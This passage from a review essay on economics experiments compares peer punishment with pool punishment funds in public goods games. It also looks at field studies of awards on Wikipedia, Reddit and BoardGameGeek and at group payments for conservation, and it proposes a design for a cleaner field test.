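In *The provision of a sanctioning system as a public good* (1986), Yamagishi let players pay voluntarily into a fund that penalised free-riders, and the fund raised contributions to the public good. According to *State or Nature* (Kamei, Putterman and Tyran, 2014), players got nothing back from their own contributions, and each unit in the fund took two units from the lowest contributor.

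Yamagishi later obtained the same main results with 48 four-person groups in North America. The Americans trusted others more than the Japanese players did and cooperated more when there was no punishment fund, but the two nationalities did not differ as predicted in how much they paid into the fund when there was one. Both populations were willing to pay for a punishment fund. The experiments don't show which system they would have preferred, because players couldn't punish each other directly.

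### Why it matters when punishers pay

*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) modelled both peer and pool punishment. Peer punishers pay for each defector they fine, after seeing the contributions. Pool punishers pay a fixed amount in advance, whether or not anyone defects.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, tested the model with a "Mutual Aid game", in which each contribution of 1 becomes 3 and the other players share it. A peer punisher pays 0.5 to fine a defector 1. A pool punisher pays 0.5 in advance, which adds 1 to the fine of every offender. For groups of five, these rules give the following payoffs:

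| Established players | Payoff of each | Lone defector | Lone pure cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer punishers | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Pool punishers who fine only defectors | 1.5 | −1 | 2 |
| Pool punishers who also fine pure cooperators | 1.5 | −1 | −2 |

All three systems deter defectors, but they treat second-order free-riders differently. Among peer punishers, a pure cooperator earns as much as everyone else because there is nobody to punish. Pure cooperators can therefore become more common by chance, until too few punishers remain to deter defection. Fining pure cooperators is impractical because, as *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014) points out, it is hard to tell punishers from non-punishers when nobody defects.

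A fund avoids this problem because its accounts show who failed to pay, but it charges each player 0.5 even when everyone contributes. A contributor who doesn't pay gains 0.5 if the fund fines only defectors, but loses 3.5 if it also fines pure cooperators.

The 2010 model therefore predicts that pool punishers will take over and remain dominant if they fine pure cooperators. Otherwise, peer punishers prevail most of the time. Occasionally pure cooperators replace them, followed by defectors and then by people who stay out of the game, before peer punishers return.

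Both predictions depend on players being able to stay out of the game. In a compulsory game, defectors win because a few punishers can't spread among them. With the payoffs above, a lone pool punisher among four defectors earns −1.5 and a lone peer punisher earns −3, while the defectors earn −0.25 each.

### Two punishment systems in the same game

In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) tested the predictions with 20 fixed groups of five. In each round, players could take a safe €0.40 or join a public goods game in which contributions of €0.50 were multiplied by 3.1. Peer punishers paid €0.50 to fine a defector €1. Players could also pay €0.50 in advance to a fund called the "police", and each payment added €1 to every offender's fine.

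Six groups had only peer punishment, six had only the fund, and eight had both. After some practice games, each group played ten rounds in which players could fine only defectors, then 15 in which they could also fine pure cooperators.

In the first ten rounds, groups with only the punishment fund rarely paid into it. Groups with both systems used neither much but, contrary to the prediction, used the fund slightly more than peer punishment. Payments to the fund increased once it could also fine pure cooperators. In groups with both systems, a majority paid into the fund in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, and a majority never used peer punishment. In groups with only peer punishment, allowing players to fine pure cooperators made no significant difference.

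The fund was expensive. Each player would earn €1.05 per round if everyone contributed and nobody paid for punishment, but only €0.55 if everyone also paid into the fund. In groups with only the fund, average earnings fell by about a third, to roughly €0.51, when the fund began to fine pure cooperators.

The study's title says that people prefer pool punishment, but the results are better evidence that the system is stable than that people prefer it. If all four partners have paid, a player who doesn't pay saves €0.50 but loses €4 in fines, so people may have paid to protect themselves. Traulsen and colleagues describe the players as trapping each other. Comparing how often players used each system may also make peer punishment look less popular than it was, because a player's willingness to punish defectors can't be observed when there are none.

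### Choosing which game to join

Zhang and colleagues had 238 students in Vienna play 50 rounds in 18 groups of 12 to 14. Before each round, players chose to join a Mutual Aid game with no punishment, with peer punishment or with a punishment fund, or to take a small sum for staying out. Those who joined a game played only with others who had made the same choice. Everyone saw how many players had chosen each option and what those players earned, and had 15 seconds to decide what to do next.

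In half of the groups the fund fined only defectors, while in the other half it fined pure cooperators too.

| | Fund fined only defectors | Fund also fined pure cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Players choosing the fund, first round | 31% | 36% |
| Players choosing the fund, last round | 19% | 63% |
| Players choosing peer punishment, first round | 56% | 55% |
| Players choosing peer punishment, last round | 48% | 33% |
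| Groups that settled on the fund | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Groups that settled on peer punishment | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Decisions to contribute, all games | 48.9% | 88.2% |

Players who joined the game with a punishment fund paid into the fund 99% of the time when it fined pure cooperators, who contribute to the public good but not to the fund, and 5% of the time when it didn't. The two sets of groups differed only in that rule, so this comparison is the best evidence that fining people who don't pay for a punishment fund helps to sustain it.

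Peer punishment was more stable than Zhang and colleagues had expected. In theory, the fund should have taken over where it fined pure cooperators, but a third of players were still choosing peer punishment at the end. Players in the peer game chose to punish in only 9% of decisions, yet this was enough to keep free-riding in that game down to 16%.

One likely reason is that players had little to gain by switching. Average earnings, including the 3 units each player received at the start of a round, were 4.49 in the peer game and 4.46 in the game with a fund. About 71% of players who changed strategy moved to one that was currently earning more. But within the peer game, punishers earned 3.78 and contributors who didn't punish earned 4.77, so the punishers might have disappeared in a longer experiment. The number of players choosing peer punishment was already falling slowly.

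The design also simplified both systems by ruling out retaliation against peer punishers and corruption of the fund. Zhang and colleagues chose not to return unused money to those who had paid in, to avoid making it too easy for the fund to succeed.

### Voting for a binding system

A group can also avoid second-order free-riding by voting for a system that everyone has to pay for. Kamei and colleagues studied this at Brown University with groups of five, who played 24 rounds with 20 points per player and r = 2. The groups voted repeatedly on whether to use automatic fines or peer punishment, in which a player could spend 1 point to take 4 from another. If they chose fines, they also voted on what to fine and how heavily.

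Groups chose automatic fines over peer punishment in 86% of 87 votes when the fines had no fixed cost, but in only 28% of 96 votes when each member had to pay 5 points per round for them. Self-interested players should have chosen the fines in both cases, because with full contributions they would earn 35 points each even after the fee, compared with 20 if peer punishment failed. Standard theory predicts that failure, but peer punishment worked surprisingly well in practice.

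The fee was a quarter of what each player could gain from full cooperation, as was the fee for Zhang and colleagues' fund, which most players eventually joined. The difference may be due to peer punishment, which was twice as powerful for its cost in Kamei and colleagues' experiment. Voting may also matter, since a player who votes for automatic fines can't be sure that the others will choose sensible ones. Nearly all groups with automatic fines did apply them to money that players kept for themselves, though 13% of individual votes were for fining contributions.

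*The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems* (Dannenberg and Gallier, 2019), a broader survey of 39 experiments, also identifies cost as one of the main barriers to adopting an institution, along with remaining incentives to free-ride and a lack of opportunities to learn. Experience seems to have mattered in Vienna, where most players initially chose peer punishment but the fund overtook it within 20 rounds.

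### Both kinds of punisher on a grid

Traulsen et al. and Zhang et al. both let players stay out of the game and tested funds used to fine pure cooperators. In *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games*, Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó (2011) simulated defectors, pure cooperators, peer punishers and pool punishers on a grid. Players could not stay out of the game, and pure cooperators were not fined.

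A pool punisher pays γ in each group, and every defector there loses β if the group has at least one pool punisher. Additional pool punishers don't increase the fine. Peer punishers each pay separately for every defector, and their fines add up. Szolnoki and colleagues compared strong peer punishment, where each act costs γ and takes β from the defector, with a weak form in which both amounts are a quarter as large. In a group of five, this means:

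| System | One punisher, four defectors | Four punishers, one defector |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | Punisher pays γ, each defector loses β | Each punisher pays γ, defector loses β |
| Strong peer | Punisher pays 4γ, each defector loses β | Each punisher pays γ, defector loses 4β |
| Weak peer | Punisher pays γ, each defector loses β/4 | Each punisher pays γ/4, defector loses β |

With strong peer punishment, pool punishers always died out. Clusters of peer punishers could impose much larger fines on the defectors around them, and had no costs where there were no defectors. Pool punishers survived only against weak peer punishment, and then mostly when the cost of punishing, γ, was low. At r = 3.8, for example, γ had to be below about 0.025.

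The two systems can also undermine each other. With r = 2, weak peer punishment, γ = 0.1 and β slightly below 0.978, a large enough patch of pool punishers can spread into the defectors' territory. But peer punishers or pure cooperators can invade the patch because they don't pay into the fund, and defectors then replace these invaders until only defectors remain. If β is above 0.978, peer punishers can defeat the defectors on their own.

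These results agree with the 2010 model, in which peer punishers usually beat pool punishers when nobody fines pure cooperators. They are less informative about the funds in the two experiments, where every payment increased the fine. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012) models, on a grid, a fund that can run out of money. The fund lasts only if its sanctions are strong enough to stop second-order free-riders from prevailing.

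### What carries over to rewards

Excluding non-payers from a reward fund works much like fining them. In the earlier example of a fund that triples payments of 0.4, a contributor who stops paying into a members-only fund saves 0.4 and loses 1.2. People would plausibly respond to this, since Zhang and colleagues' players mostly chose whatever was earning more, but that evidence comes from fines rather than exclusion. Exclusion is also more limited than fining, because a fund can set a fine higher than whatever people save by not paying, but can't withhold more than the reward.

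The case for preferring a pool to peers is weaker for rewards than for punishment. When everyone contributes, peer punishers are hard to identify, but peer rewarders are most active, so others can notice who has stopped rewarding. This may be one reason why Rand and colleagues' players kept rewarding each other. In a large group, however, players might struggle to keep track of who rewards, and a fund with a list of members could regain its advantage.

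People who choose a punishment fund over peer punishment pay for its upkeep in return for a more stable system. Rewards don't involve this trade-off, at least in the introduction's example, where each player spends 0.4 per round under either system when everyone contributes and rewards. Running a reward fund might add administrative costs, and Kamei and colleagues' results suggest that even a moderate fixed fee could put people off. But no experiment has offered players a choice between a reward fund and peer rewards, and members might mind a fee less if they got money back every round.

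Rewards also need more people to pay for them. In the Mutual Aid game, one peer punisher's fine cancels out a defector's gain, and the punisher pays only when someone defects. A few punishers can therefore protect a large group cheaply, as they seem to have done in Vienna. In the introduction's example of peer rewards, contributing is worthwhile only if at least two of a player's four partners give rewards in every round. A few rewarders could support a large group only if each spent far more or someone else supplied the money.

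## Awards and payments outside the laboratory

Field experiments show that an award costing almost nothing can lead some people to keep contributing to a real public good. The effect depends on who receives the award, and a recent experiment on Reddit found no effect. None of these experiments compared the same award from a peer and from an organisation among similar people, so they can't show which source works better. Studies of conservation payments compare ways of paying groups and individuals, but the money always comes from outside the group.

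### Barnstars for established Wikipedia editors

Anyone can read Wikipedia, but a small minority of volunteers write most of it. Editors can reward each other with a "barnstar", an award they post publicly on the recipient's page.

Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, listed the 144,120 people who had edited the English Wikipedia in the previous 30 days and kept the most productive 1%. They removed administrators and anyone who already had a barnstar. They then drew 200 of the remaining editors at random, gave barnstars to a random half, and counted all 200 editors' edits to articles for 90 days.

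Activity fell in both groups, as expected after selecting people at their busiest, but it fell less among the recipients. Five recipients stopped editing, as did 14 people in the comparison group. Restivo and van de Rijt report that a barnstar raised median productivity by 60% and that the difference lasted all 90 days.

The 60% figure is hard to reconcile with their description of the data. They report that the median recipient's edits after the award came to 2.94 times the total for the 30 days before it, compared with 2.21 times in the other group. That difference is 33%. It is 60% only if both figures include the edits made before the award, in which case subtracting those edits leaves 1.94 and 1.21.

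Other editors later gave barnstars to 12 of the 100 recipients but to only 2 of the 100 people in the comparison group. The 12 had been no more productive than the other recipients, so a first award seems to attract more. The people in the comparison group were among Wikipedia's most active contributors, yet their peers rewarded only 2% of them in three months. The rate among all very active editors is probably higher, since the experiment excluded anyone who already had a barnstar. Still, many people who deserve an award may never get one if their peers have to give it.

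In a second study, published in 2014, Restivo and van de Rijt included editors from the rest of the most active 10%. Barnstars increased work only among the top 1%. Less active recipients did no more than before, and they were more likely to stop editing than similar editors without an award. The top group may be the same 200 editors as in the first study, since 19 people stopped editing in each study. If so, the second study may not independently confirm that barnstars work.

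### An official award for newcomers

*Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (Gallus, 2017) tested an award from an organised body on the German-language Wikipedia, which was struggling to keep new editors. Several respected editors became the award's official founders, under Wikipedia's Swiss portal. Winners received a picture and a message on their discussion page, and their pseudonyms appeared on a public list.

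About 3,000 people a month made their first edit to an article. To be eligible, they needed at least two edits spread over five days or more, and at least one contribution that other editors hadn't deleted. Screening also excluded vandals, advertisers and duplicate accounts. This left about 370 people a month, from whom Gallus drew 150 winners at random. The award's page didn't mention the lottery, so winners could believe that someone had chosen them for their work.

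The main outcome was whether a newcomer made at least one edit of any kind in the following month. Over 11 months, the experiment compared 1,617 recipients with 2,390 eligible newcomers who received nothing.

| Period after the award | Active, with award | Active, without award |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 42% | 35% |
| First quarter | 52% | 47% |
| Second quarter | 34% | 31% |
| Third quarter | 27% | 24% |
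| Fourth quarter | 26% | 23% |
| Fifth quarter | 21% | 20% |

The differences are statistically significant until the fifth quarter. Across all the rounds, the award kept about 110 more people active in the first month. Thank-you messages account for little of this, since the difference was still 5 percentage points when Gallus excluded edits to the award's page and the newcomers' own pages. The share who edited an article rose from 32% to 36%.

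The later figures show the effect of entering the whole scheme rather than of a single award. The founders chose some winners on merit for second and third awards during the first two quarters, and other editors may have given winners more attention.

Official awards seem to have encouraged newcomers, while barnstars seem to have driven away less active editors. But the "less active" editors in the barnstar study were among the top 10%, so they were not comparable to people who had just made their first edits. The two studies also used different language editions and messages. Gallus's message to winners included the number of potential candidates, over 4,000, which made the award sound more exclusive than a compliment from one editor.

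Gallus's scheme also differs from those in the models because it had no reward fund and rewarded a fixed number of people instead of everyone who qualified.

### Awards on Reddit

Users of the discussion site Reddit could pay $1.99 to give a post a Gold Award. Burtch, He and colleagues (2021), in *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?*, randomly and anonymously gave these awards to 905 users' posts over two months. Burtch told Bauer College of Business (2021), in *How Do We Manage the Crowd?*, that recipients couldn't tell who had given the award or why.

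Recipients then wrote longer and more frequent posts, and the effect was strongest among newcomers. An early version, *Peer Recognition Increases User Content Generation but Reduces Content Novelty* (2019), reports a 6.6% increase in the probability of posting. *Peer Awards*, a summary by the nonprofit Prosocial Design Network, reports that the researchers chose among high-quality posts in three creative-writing forums and that the effect wore off by the second week. The new posts were also more similar to the one that had won the award, which could be a drawback for communities that need variety.

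A more recent study, *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026), found no such increase. The researchers selected 2,442 posts and comments by relatively inexperienced users in 12 Reddit forums about advice and general knowledge. They left some without an award and gave the rest a $1 award with a short message. The message came from either an apparently human account or an obvious bot. It praised the recipient's logic, empathy or integrity, or explained that the recipient had won a lottery.

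None of the eight combinations significantly increased how much people wrote in the next 12 hours. Recipients of a lottery award from a bot wrote less than the comparison group, but Oda and colleagues did not adjust the significance levels for the many comparisons they made. Gallus also chose her award winners at random, but they didn't know it. An award may therefore work only if the recipient believes that somebody valued the contribution.

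Oda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the conflict with the earlier result. Their awards were not anonymous, so recipients may have read them as invitations to chat, and people did often reply to the apparently human accounts. Reddit had also replaced its award system since the earlier study, which may have made awards less meaningful. Each group had fewer than 300 people, so the researchers could have missed a small effect. Their shorter study period may also matter, since someone who posted again three days later would count in a two-week study but not in a 12-hour one.

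### Peers and a platform on the same website

On BoardGameGeek, a website about board games, users can give each other "likes" and tips in the site's own currency. The site also awards badges and pays users in the same currency for reviews and new discussions. Paridar, Ameri and Honka (2023), in *More, Faster, and Better?*, analysed ten years of activity by 16,801 users, comparing what people wrote with the rewards they had received in the previous three days.

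Paridar and colleagues found that likes and tips from other users led to more posts, which were also longer and more informative, while badges and payments from the site led to fewer and shorter posts. This is the most direct field comparison of peer rewards with rewards from the site, but nobody assigned the rewards at random. The study controls statistically for the user, the day and the post that earned each reward, but these controls may not account for every other difference.

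The timing is a bigger problem. A user earns the first review badge after 5 reviews and the next after another 45. Users are therefore furthest from the next badge just after earning one, and may slow down then even if the prospect of the badge had encouraged them to write the first 5 reviews. A study of behavior after a reward can't detect this earlier effect. Timing is less of a problem for likes and tips, which have no fixed target.

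Volunteers vote on how much currency the site should pay for each review, so the site supplies the money but peers help decide who gets how much.

### Paying groups to protect a resource

Governments and donors often pay people to protect forests or farmland. In developing countries, they frequently pay a whole community, which creates another free-rider problem. Suppose a donor pays a village group 1 unit for each surviving tree, and the group's five members share the money equally. A member who saves a tree receives only 0.2 units, the same as each of the four who did nothing. If the donor paid individuals for their own trees, that member would receive the whole unit.

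Gatiso, Vollan and colleagues (2017), in *If Possible, Incentivize Individuals Not Groups*, compared group and individual payments in a forest-conservation game with 450 participants in 34 Ugandan villages. One scheme paid the community, another paid individuals equally, and a third paid individuals according to performance. As the title indicates, the researchers recommend paying individuals where possible. This isn't always practical, since a donor might be able to measure a shared forest's condition without knowing who protected it.

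If the payment has to go to a group, the donor can pay for each unit of success or only when the group reaches a target. A target can make one member's effort decisive, as in the threshold game described earlier. *Incentivizing Conservation of de facto Community Owned Forests* tested both schemes in Burkina Faso, with tree survival as the outcome. Targets produced more cooperation on intermediate measures, but more trees survived when payments rose steadily with the survival rate. The study attributes this to the harsh conditions, which made survival hard to predict. If drought may kill the trees anyway, extra work under a target might not bring the group any closer to being paid, whereas a steady scheme still pays for each tree the work saves.

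The group also has to divide the money, which is harder when some members have higher costs. Suppose two farmers earn a joint bonus of 10, and the work costs one of them 2 and the other 4. Equal shares would leave them with 3 and 1, so they would have to split the bonus into 4 and 6 to end up with 2 each.

Bouma, Dijk and colleagues (2019) compared these two rules in *Analysing group contract design using a threshold public goods experiment*. According to their working paper, they designed the game with an association of Dutch farmer collectives and recruited participants at a university and a farm-management training centre. In their first study, contributions and earnings were higher when the bonuses left everyone with the same payoff, but in the second, the rules made no significant difference. Groups did better when the target was set from outside, possibly because this made it easier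 to coordinate.

Farmers may also behave differently from the students in most laboratory games. *Can collective conditionality improve agri-environmental contracts?* found that farmers playing a game about subsidies for protecting water quality cooperated more successfully than students had in an earlier version. However, the students' version didn't mention farming or water, so the wording could explain part of the difference.

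Another concern is that payments might weaken people's own motivation to protect the environment. *Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior* (2023) points out that most evidence on this comes from games that measure the effect within minutes of a payment. Such games can't show what happens when a payment scheme ends after several years.

### What a clean field test would hold fixed

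The three main award experiments differ in almost everything besides the apparent source of the award.

| | Restivo and van de Rijt, 2012 | Gallus | Burtch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent giver | Another editor | An official project | An anonymous user |
| Recipients | Top 1% of editors | New editors | Authors of creative writing |
| Price of an award | Nothing | Nothing | $1.99, paid by the researchers |
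| Outcome | Number of article edits | Any edit | Frequency and length of posts |
| How long the effect lasted | At least 90 days | About a year | About a week |

Researchers also gave the "peer" awards, so the results show how people respond to an award that seems to come from a peer, but not whether real peers would give enough of them. Barnstars are free to give, so even real ones provide little evidence about second-order free-riding, and the impact-to-cost ratio means little for them.

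Field experiments that assign awards at random measure how an award affects people who have already received it. But in the models and most laboratory games, rewards work mainly because people expect to earn them by contributing. Testing the effect of that expectation in the field requires telling people about the reward in advance.

A clean test would use similar communities on one platform and give them the same budget, the same kind of reward and the same publicity. For example, every member of a forum could receive ten credits a month that they can spend on something they value. The researchers would then randomly assign each forum to one of four rules:

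- Members can only keep their credits or spend them on themselves.
- Members can also give credits to particular contributors.
- Members can also pay credits into a fund, which divides them among everyone who meets a published standard.
- The platform puts a fixed share of everyone's credits into the same fund automatically.

Comparing the second and third rules would show whether voluntary pooling works better than peer rewarding, and comparing the third and fourth would show how much the results depend on compulsion. A credit would need to be worth the same to recipients under every rule. The researchers would also need to track people who received nothing, and run the study long enough to see whether members stopped paying for rewards.

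Such a test would need many participants. If one kind of reward kept 42% of newcomers active and another kept 39%, detecting the difference with the usual 80% probability would take about 4,200 people for each kind, more than Gallus had in her whole experiment. Assigning whole forums rather than individuals would require even more people, because members of the same forum influence each other.
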